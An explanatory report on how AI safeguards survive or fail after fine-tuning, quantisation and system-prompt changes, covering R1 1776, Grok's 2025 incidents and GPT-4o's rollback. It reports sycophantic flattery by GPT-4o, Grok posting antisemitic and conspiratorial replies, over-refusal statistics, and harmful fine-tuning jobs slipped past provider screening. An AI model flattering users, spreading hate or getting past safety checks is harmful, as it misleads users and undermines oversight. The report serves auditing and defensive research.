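Researchers disagree about how well careful selection of training examples preserves safeguards. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training, and it still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the 1,000 examples that their filter rated safest, and it answered fewer than 4%. The gap could be due to the groups' different ways of ranking examples, or to Guo and colleagues changing all the weights while Zhang and colleagues used LoRA.

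In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a different defence. They treated lost refusals as a case of forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Their most reliable remedy, dark experience replay, stores some safety examples together with the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. Fine-tuning then includes these examples and penalises the model for departing from the stored scores. A hosted provider could add this to every job without involving the customer.

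Alssum and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 2 7B that they had safety-trained themselves. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 maths problems, the model answered 66.0% of harmful requests, averaged over three tests. With 250 safety examples replayed during training, it answered 0.5%. The share of new maths problems it solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%, a loss of about a ninth of its correct answers. The need for a defence varied with the task. The model answered 46.4% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on programming, but only 6.2% after fine-tuning on classifying film reviews.

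Replay's larger drawback was over-refusal. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues found that the model trained on maths with replay refused 14.4% of the harmless test requests, compared with 1.3% without replay. A method that stores no safety examples and instead keeps the model's activations close to the original's had 3.0% over-refusal and 2.7% harmful compliance. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, harmful compliance rose to 55.6% with this method, compared with 3.5% with replay. A provider doesn't know in advance how much of a customer's data is harmful, which is a strong reason to prefer replay despite the extra refusals.

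Repairing a model after fine-tuning is harder for a provider than the experiments of Guo and colleagues suggest, because they knew exactly what they had done to their models. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a provider may not know which examples caused the damage, how those examples altered the model, or whether the customer will fine-tune it again. The paper proposes strengthening the model before any customer trains it.

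### Screening, tests and records

Providers check the customer's data before training. Microsoft explains in its Azure cloud service documentation that a job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity level. The customer learns which categories of harm caused the failure and pays nothing for the job. OpenAI has also screened training data since it launched its service.

Qi and colleagues got harmful fine-tuning jobs past OpenAI's screening in 2023, and Egler, Schulman and Carlini did so again in 2025 (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*). Screening for harmful content also cannot catch ordinary data that happens to weaken refusals, because that data contains nothing harmful.

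Tests of the finished model do not have this limit, because they measure how the model behaves regardless of the cause. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and advice on committing illegal acts. If too many replies in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The customer can change the data and try again. Microsoft also evaluates a fine-tuned model before the customer can deploy it.

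OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests, which is sensible because its categories are broad. Malware and fraud, where Qi and colleagues saw some of the most consistent losses, presumably both fall under illegal acts, so a serious loss in one could go unnoticed in the average. None of the 13 categories covers over-refusal.

Egler and colleagues tried to improve on such checks with an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests suited to what it found. The researchers tested it on eight malicious jobs and five benign ones, all run through OpenAI's service, and audited each job 20 times. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the benign ones.

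Catching 56% of malicious jobs with a 1% false positive rate would be impressive for a single investigation but awkward at the scale of OpenAI's service. If 100 of every 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and flag about 1,000 honest customers. The 1% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 audits of honest jobs. Some of the agent's apparent mistakes were partly right, because it had found real weaknesses that honest training had accidentally introduced. A provider might reasonably block such a model, but it would have no grounds to punish the customer.

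After deployment, OpenAI relies on its usage rules. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors how customers use them. For each fine-tuning job, it logs the customer's organisation, the base model, the training file, the start and finish times, the training settings, the name of the resulting version and the results of the safety tests. It also keeps checkpoints from the last three passes through the data, so a customer can go back to an earlier stage of training.

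The provider and the customer can easily use these records to audit a hosted change, but auditing it is almost impossible for anyone else. A person chatting with a company's assistant can't see the records and may not know that the company fine-tuned the model. An outside researcher can't download the fine-tuned weights to compare them with the original ones.

While the base model remains in service, the customer can undo the change simply by putting the base model's name back in the API requests. OpenAI can also undo it without the customer, since the private version runs only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but in *Deprecations*, its schedule of models being withdrawn, it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

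Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued in a policy brief based on the 2023 experiments that closed models which customers can fine-tune through an API are much closer to open models in risk. The evidence supports this if risk means how easily refusals disappear. The main objection is that OpenAI keeps control of the fine-tuned model. It can refuse to deploy the model, monitor how the customer uses it and switch it off later, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do none of these things to a copy on somebody else's computer.

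### The wind-down

OpenAI is closing the service in stages. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one. From 2 July, OpenAI also barred organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned versions will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, among others. Even before that date, the service did not support OpenAI's newest models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed only GPT-4o, o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 family as available for fine-tuning.

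OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

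The wind-down also removes one way to repair a model. A customer who finds that a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing some harmful requests can now retrain it with safety examples. After 6 January, the customer will have to return to the base model, write a stricter system prompt or add filters around the fine-tuned model.

When Sawers wrote in May 2026, other large providers had not followed OpenAI, and businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Either offer may have changed since. Sawers wrote for the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for improving coding agents without retraining them. Open-weight models are unaffected, and anyone who has downloaded one can fine-tune it without a provider's screening, tests or logs.

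## Perplexity's R1 1776 and the effect of compressing a model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. A month later the American search company Perplexity released a version fine-tuned to discuss them, and named it R1 1776 after the year of the US Declaration of Independence. Few people outside China would call R1's refusals a safeguard, but training built them into the weights, as it does refusals to help with malware. What happened when Perplexity compressed the model is therefore relevant to both kinds of refusal.

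### How Perplexity retrained and tested R1

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity retrained R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to spot those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts. The company paired each prompt with a factual answer that included written reasoning in R1's style, then fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

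Perplexity tested both models on about 1,000 sensitive prompts. Human annotators and language models judged whether each reply evaded the question or sanitised the answer. They found censorship in about 85% of the original model's replies and in none of R1 1776's. On most academic tests, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point. The largest drop was from 80.96% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition.

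Perplexity released two models under the name R1 1776. The full model has 671 billion weights. The smaller one, R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B, is built on Meta's Llama and scored 0.2 on Perplexity's measure of censorship, compared with 80.53 for DeepSeek's own Llama-based version. Perplexity published both in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits for each weight.

An outside test in March 2025 had less favorable results. Researchers who study Chinese media questioned Perplexity's free version, and China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this version handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still described the island as an inalienable part of China.

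### Refusals in the 8-bit copy

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, looked for refusals without using a fixed list of questions. Their program prompts a model to name subjects it avoids, then uses each one to find more. The model then writes and answers six requests about each subject, and the program counts the subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half of them. On a model whose safety training data are public, the program found about five in six of the topics the model had been trained to refuse.

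Rager and colleagues ran this search on the published BF16 copy of the 70-billion-weight R1 1776 and on a copy quantised to 8 bits, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights, Covid-19, and Taiwan and Xinjiang, while the BF16 copy refused none of them. When given a request about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer, while the BF16 copy explained the protests. The pattern held in both English and Chinese. They report whole topics rather than a refusal rate, so it is unclear how much the change would affect an ordinary user, but a difference of ten to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

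Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's own API, so the company's customers had been affected too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running a quantised version of the model, although the company had evaluated an unquantised one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Quantisation doesn't explain very well the Chinese answers that China Media Project had seen a month earlier, although the dates fit. China Media Project got better answers in English and official talking points in Chinese, whereas the 8-bit copy refused in both languages. Perplexity's training may instead have worked less well in Chinese.

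### How rounding can lose a learned change

The simplest form of quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the formula. For a block of weights stored in N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign, divided by 2 to the power N − 1. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 200 ÷ 8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200 ÷ 128 ≈ 1.56 at 8 bits. (Real weights are mostly small fractions, but the arithmetic is the same.)

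Suppose one weight in that block is 30, and fine-tuning then raises it by either 3 or 0.2:

| Weight | Stored at 4 bits | Stored at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30, before fine-tuning | 25 | 29.69 |
| 33, after a larger change | 25 | 32.81 |
| 30.2, after a smaller change | 25 | 29.69 |

The 4-bit copy loses both changes, and the 8-bit copy keeps only the larger one. If fine-tuning moves most weights by much less than the gap between the values the compressed format can store, the compressed fine-tuned model will have nearly the same weights as the compressed original and may behave like it.

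Rounding can also enlarge small changes. A weight that moves from 37 to 38 crosses the midpoint between 25 and 50, so the 4-bit copy turns a change of 1 into a change of 25. If the weights are spread evenly between the stored values, a shift of 1 leaves 24 in 25 of the rounded weights unchanged and moves the other by 25. The effect of fine-tuning on the weights then survives in a much noisier form, and only testing can show whether the behaviour survives too.

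Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran such a test on models that had been through "unlearning", which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget particular material, in this case news articles and the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning with methods designed to keep them useful, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. This rose to 83% when the models were quantised to 4 bits, but at 8 bits they behaved much like the uncompressed models.

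That makes R1 1776 hard to explain this way, because the copy that refused was an 8-bit one. Contributors to a LessWrong thread, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, guessed that Perplexity's fine-tuning might have shifted the weights by less than even the 8-bit gap, or that the model might have learned a brittle way of not refusing that a small numerical error could break. Another contributor noted that DeepSeek had trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so quantising might partly restore its original state. This could apply to the full model, but Rager and colleagues compressed a version built on Llama. One contributor wanted to see how far the fine-tuning had moved each weight. DeepSeek and Perplexity have both published their weights, so anyone with enough storage could check.

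However compression brought the refusals back, it could do so only because the fine-tuning had left most of what produced them in place. Compression, like a refusal-direction edit, can be undone only with the original file, so anyone who downloaded one of the 18 quantised versions listed on the smaller model's page would need the BF16 copy.

### Quantisation and safety refusals

For refusals that come from a developer's own safety training, compression often makes little difference and occasionally makes a very large one. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared compressed copies of six small models with their originals, or with the most precise copy available. Some were in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models at home, at several levels of precision. Others used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that look at sample text while deciding how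 to round. The last column of the table counts copies that lost at least ten percentage points of refusal while their answers stayed about as good as before. (The last two columns use slightly different counts of refusals.)

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal, in points | Copies with refusal down and quality intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
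| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

The three 4-bit formats gave very different results, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain the loss of refusals. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, where the refusal rate fell 68 points while the quality score rose. Mistral 7B lost 12 to 16 points under AWQ and GPTQ. One possible reason for these losses is that the sample text for both methods usually comes from general sources such as Wikipedia, which contain few refusals to preserve, but Kadadekar did not test this.

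Examining the models' internals did not help predict which compressed copies would stop refusing harmful requests. The refusal direction, an internal pattern that Arditi and colleagues identified, had a similarity above 0.97 to the original's in every compressed copy that Kadadekar examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing. A check of this direction would have passed them all, and only sending the harmful requests again exposed the loss.

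Language models graded the replies, and for one copy the grader's refusal rate differed by 65 points from the rate found by matching set phrases. Kadadekar used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to regrade 11,470 replies. Its grades matched the first grader's on 89.9% of them, and all the worrying copies stayed in that group. The bigger limitation is that no model had more than about 7 billion weights, so we can't tell from these results how a model ten or a hundred times larger would behave.

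Other evidence is also mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression strengthened refusal in some models and moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the compression step to repair a model whose refusals had weakened during fine-tuning. The process took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights.

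The 8-bit R1 1776 changed completely, although Kadadekar's 8-bit copies barely did. The most likely reason is that R1 1776 
learned to answer in a short, late round of fine-tuning, which would change the weights less than a developer's full safety training. If so, compression could also undo a company's fine-tuning to make a model refuse more, and the company should test the compressed copy it plans to deploy.

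### Testing which copy a host runs

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and each chooses the precision at which it runs them. Featherless offers Perplexity's smaller model under Perplexity's name for it, but discloses on the model's page that it runs in FP8, an 8-bit format (*perplexity-ai/r1-1776-distill-llama-70b*, 2025). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that in the summer of 2024, only two of nine hosts disclosed any optimisation that altered a model's output.

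Outsiders can measure the difference. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B under one name. Thirteen ran it at full precision and averaged 99.7 for similarity to a reference. The six that providers labelled FP8 or "Turbo" averaged 92.1 and scored 5.5 and 9 points lower on two mathematics tests.

Gao and colleagues devised a test that works even if a host discloses nothing. The tester sends 25 prompts to the host ten times each, does the same with a trusted copy of the model, and counts how often two replies to a prompt have the same token in the same position. Replies from one model vary, but if the host is running the same model as the copy, its replies should resemble the copy's as much as they resemble each other. With 250 replies from each side and the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected various kinds of compression and watermarking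 a median of 77.4% of the time. It was weaker when it compared characters instead of tokens, and hosts often return only characters.

They then audited 31 services offering Llama models, at less than a dollar for each set of prompts, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's services failed on every set of prompts. The outputs of one were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test can't show whether the cause was quantisation, a changed setting or a bug. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed.

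Eight-bit copies are harder to detect. Gao and colleagues detected them fairly well, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that none of three tests, including one of the same type as theirs, reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a method that needs the host's cooperation. The method flagged most 8-bit copies, but with false alarms held to 1%, it detected only 4% to 45% of cases for one small Qwen model, depending on the task.

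When a test fails to distinguish a copy from the original model, the failure is usually harmless, because the copy will mostly behave like the original. The 8-bit copy of R1 1776 is an exception. It differed sharply from the original on ten groups of topics and perhaps very little elsewhere, so a test built on Wikipedia paragraphs, as Gao and colleagues' main one was, could easily have missed the difference. A test for changes in refusals has to include requests that show whether the model refuses when it should, or refuses when it should not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, included harmful requests among its prompts and warns that a pass covers only the samples tested.

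A tester who can run the published weights can do much better. When software picks tokens at random, it works from a number called a seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that an honest host and the tester's own copy choose the same token over 98% of the time if both use the same seed or switch the randomness off. Harmless differences in hardware cause the few disagreements, and quantisation adds more and larger disagreements. The paper's test identified 4-bit copies almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output, a page or less of text. However, running a model with 70 billion weights is expensive, and running one with 671 billion is even more so.

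The cheapest approach avoids that by comparing two hosted services. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, and compare how often each option comes up. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The method was good at detecting when a reseller had substituted one model for another, but those trials paired different models, so they provide little evidence about compressed copies of the same one. An altered system prompt or setting can also trigger a false alarm, and a dishonest reseller that recognises the questions can send them to the real model.

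Such a comparison also depends on the reference running the model its owner thinks it is running. In March 2025 the obvious reference for R1 1776 was Perplexity's own API, which was running a quantised copy. A host serving the same quantised copy would have matched it, while a host running the published BF16 weights might have failed the comparison. An attested reference avoids this problem by tying the comparison to a particular file.

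## Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

A provider can change a hosted model's behaviour for every user by rewriting the system prompt, without altering the weights. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed instructions in the system prompt for public failures of its chatbot Grok. Both failures mainly involved the version of Grok that replies to people who tag it on X, the social network that xAI owns.

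In the first failure, one person rewrote Grok's instructions without approval. This had little to do with refusal, but the same access would let someone delete an instruction to refuse. In the second failure, according to xAI, Grok answered requests that it should have declined.

### The change of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered Grok's prompt so that the bot would give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement that xAI posted the next evening and VentureBeat reproduced in full. xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its internal policies.

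Grok began answering unrelated questions by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely unsupported claim about attacks on white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites as examples questions about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Someone who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about killings of farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users complained that this was off topic, Grok apologised and then returned to South Africa. Users found the fault before xAI commented on it, and CNBC reproduced it.

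xAI restored the earlier prompt. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* puts the repair at a few hours after the fault appeared, though xAI gave no time for it. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same change, as DeepLearning.AI reports in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. An instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of one subject could well spill over into another. But if the repair really took only a few hours, the old prompt should have been back by 15 May, so either the repair took longer or the prompt was not the whole cause.

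Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat the genocide claims as real, told CNBC that it had no such programming, and later blamed a rogue employee. These explanations are not good evidence, because a chatbot keeps no log of edits to its prompt, and Grok could have been repeating posts on X by the time it mentioned the employee.

xAI did not name the person responsible, publish the inserted text or explain how the change got past its review process, which it said the person had "circumvented". Something similar had happened in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said then that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

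After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

### Sixteen hours in July

Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that prepares input for the bot's model. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, when xAI switched off the bot's replies.

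To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see whether the fault disappears. In an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company blamed three of the old instructions. One encouraged bluntness, another told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked for engaging replies that sounded human.

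xAI found that those instructions led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or declined. They also led it to express unethical opinions to keep users engaged. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". None of the instructions mentions refusing, and two of them would look harmless to most reviewers.

xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt. It also deleted the offensive posts, according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. Replacing the prompt can't make people forget what the bot posted, and screenshots survive.

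In the same account, xAI said the cause was independent of the language model behind Grok. The programmer Ian Bicking disagreed in a comment that Willison quotes. He argued that changing the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, so xAI must have been less strict about safety generally. Both could be right, since the instructions may have triggered the failure while the model's training determined how bad it got.

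### How far a system prompt moves refusal

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiment on this question. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts and under none. The prompts came in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Some prompts were vague, some spelled out conditions, and some added a default for doubtful cases.

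If a prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, it may have improved the model's judgment, or it may only have made the model readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study memory. Call the share of harmful requests that a model refuses H and the share of harmless requests that it refuses F. A function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

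- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A high d′ means that a model is good at refusing harmful requests while accepting harmless ones, and a low c means that it refuses readily.

The prompts mostly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that prioritized answering and 0.302 under prompts that prioritized refusal. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. The prompts changed discriminability much less, and less consistently, but it varied widely between models. Among models that received the full set of requests, it ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B.

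The table applies the two average criteria to three imaginary models. The percentages follow from the formulas and are not measurements.

| Discriminability (d′) | Answering first: harmful refused | Answering first: harmless refused | Refusal first: harmful refused | Refusal first: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48% | 15% | 58% | 21% |
| 2.4 | 74% | 4% | 82% | 7% |
| 3.0 | 83% | 2% | 88% | 4% |

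The choice of model matters more than the prompt, though the prompt matters in every row. With a prompt favouring answers, the best model refuses 83% of harmful requests. The middling model refuses 82% with a prompt favouring refusal, but it also refuses far more harmless requests.

More detailed prompts had a similar effect. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague instructions to 0.363 with instructions that included conditions and a default. The models refused more, but they did not reliably get better at telling the requests apart. A company that writes a longer and stricter prompt should expect more over-refusal as well as more safety.

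Other kinds of instruction can change the response without adding a flat refusal. Prompts that favoured safe alternatives raised the share of replies offering one from 2.8% to 6.8%, and prompts that favoured clarification raised the share of replies asking a question from 32.3% to 47.4%. By comparison, prompts that favoured refusal raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. (These are shares of all responses, many of them to harmless requests, so they say little about harmful compliance.)

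The experiment probably underestimates the effect a system prompt can have, because most of the prompts that favoured answering still restricted the model to safe requests, and none was meant to remove safeguards. The leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. The labels are also rough. A small Llama model first classified each reply, and a human who checked 105 replies agreed with the final label on 72.

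Smaller experiments support this. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that changing only the system prompt can substantially raise or lower refusals. Prompts that stressed safety made over-refusal worse but did not make the models refuse everything. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found similar effects in models that take spoken input, except MiMo-Audio, which hardly reacted to the prompt. In an extreme case, the safety prompt that Wang, Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3 stopped it from answering almost any difficult harmless request.

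None of these experiments included Grok or tested instructions about tone, so they can't settle the argument between xAI and Bicking. They give Bicking some support, because similar instructions had very different results in different models. xAI probably identified the trigger correctly, but a more robustly trained model would probably have reacted less to it.

### The May promises, tested in July

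PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published prompt over the weekend of 4 July to tell the bot that it need not avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok's antisemitic posts followed a few days later, and outsiders connected them to the change. Willison first guessed that the cause was this line and another about media bias, both public on GitHub.

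xAI then blamed different lines. In a post about another version of the chatbot, Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the instruction about not minding giving offence was absent from the history of the published prompts. The repository had therefore sent careful readers to the wrong lines, if xAI's explanation is correct. Nobody outside the company can check whether it is, because repeating the ablations would require the complete instructions and the system that ran them. The published lines may have contributed too.

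Willison blamed xAI's practice of copying prompts into the repository by hand and urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when deploying it. This would help with ordinary edits, but it might not have caught the July fault, in which a change to other code brought back old instructions, unless the software published everything it sent to the model.

The same difficulty affects the review that xAI had promised to require before employees could change the prompt, because a reviewer who looked only at prompt edits would have had nothing to examine on 7 July. To catch a fault like this, a company has to assemble the full input after any change to the surrounding software and test the model on it. The tests would need to include threads full of hateful posts, since a polite question on its own might have got a normal answer.

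Monitoring worked somewhat better, but not well. xAI wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. Even if xAI noticed them only at noon, the bot kept posting for about three more hours.

A week later, after the release of Grok 4, xAI changed the prompts to fix two odd habits and published the changes on GitHub, as it had promised. Willison describes both habits in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a joke about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. Because the changes were public, Willison could match each new line to the fault it was meant to fix. One line told Grok to rely on its own analysis, and the other told it to distrust outside sources about its identity. xAI later tightened the second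 line, according to the public history.

### What the model reads besides the published prompt

Grok gave its surname as MechaHitler because of a web page. The prompt did not tell it to use that name, so someone who had read only the prompt could not have predicted the answer. The bot on X also receives users' posts as input, and models in other products receive tool descriptions, notes about the user or text retrieved from documents. Public prompt repositories usually include none of this. For example, Anthropic's published prompts for claude.ai leave out the tool descriptions.

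Even a developer who writes the system prompt may not see everything the model receives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without a system prompt, and it answered correctly. It did so again when he added a system prompt telling it to speak French. The model can't know the date from training, so OpenAI must have been adding text of its own. Willison wrote that he would be much more comfortable with the hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

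A matching prompt does not guarantee matching weights either. The Decoder reports that Grok once named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X but had stopped by April 2025, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted something else on its servers. Grok's searches might also have returned different posts and articles, so the evidence is only suggestive. When someone asked for openness about these other controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

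A signed hash is much less useful for a hosted prompt than for a model file. xAI could publish a hash of the prompt it claims to use, but an outsider can't compute the hash of the text its servers actually send to the model. Asking the chatbot for its prompt is a poor substitute. When a user tried this with Grok 4 Heavy, a costlier version of Grok 4, the model seemed to refuse. Willison later added that the refusal might be a display fault, and that the text other users obtained might be the prompt for ordinary Grok 4.

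### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI had dealt with a fault in the weights themselves a few weeks before xAI's May incident. It began releasing an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI regarded this as a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health, although the update had not removed the model's refusals.

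OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a two-step repair. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April, it started returning users to the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI evidently considered the prompt change only a stopgap, since it went on to replace the weights.

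The cause was mostly in training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Unlike the person who edited Grok's prompt in May, OpenAI's staff followed the company's review process when they released this update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the favorable results. It has since promised to add a sycophancy test and to let personality problems block a release. xAI's stricter checks would also miss faults they weren't designed to look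 for.

Outsiders could follow the first step of OpenAI's repair only because of a leak. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, asked whether anyone had saved both versions, and a well-known jailbreaker had. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone, much like one of the lines that xAI would blame in July. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had just announced that the launch prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found a fix, but in a fuller explanation on 2 May, OpenAI mainly blamed the training. A public prompt repository would have promptly shown the patch of 27 April but not the more important change three days earlier.

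OpenAI could undo that change because it still had the earlier weights and ran every copy of the model itself. xAI could undo changes to Grok's prompt for the same reasons. Users of either product could do little except stop using it. Operators have more control through their own system prompts, within limits the provider sets.

### Which companies publish their prompts

The May incident persuaded some people that every AI company should publish its system prompts, as xAI had promised to do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for this in *Make The Prompt Public*, noting that a company's prompt can contain legal and public-relations priorities that users never see.

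In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chat products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report is for regulators, not the public.

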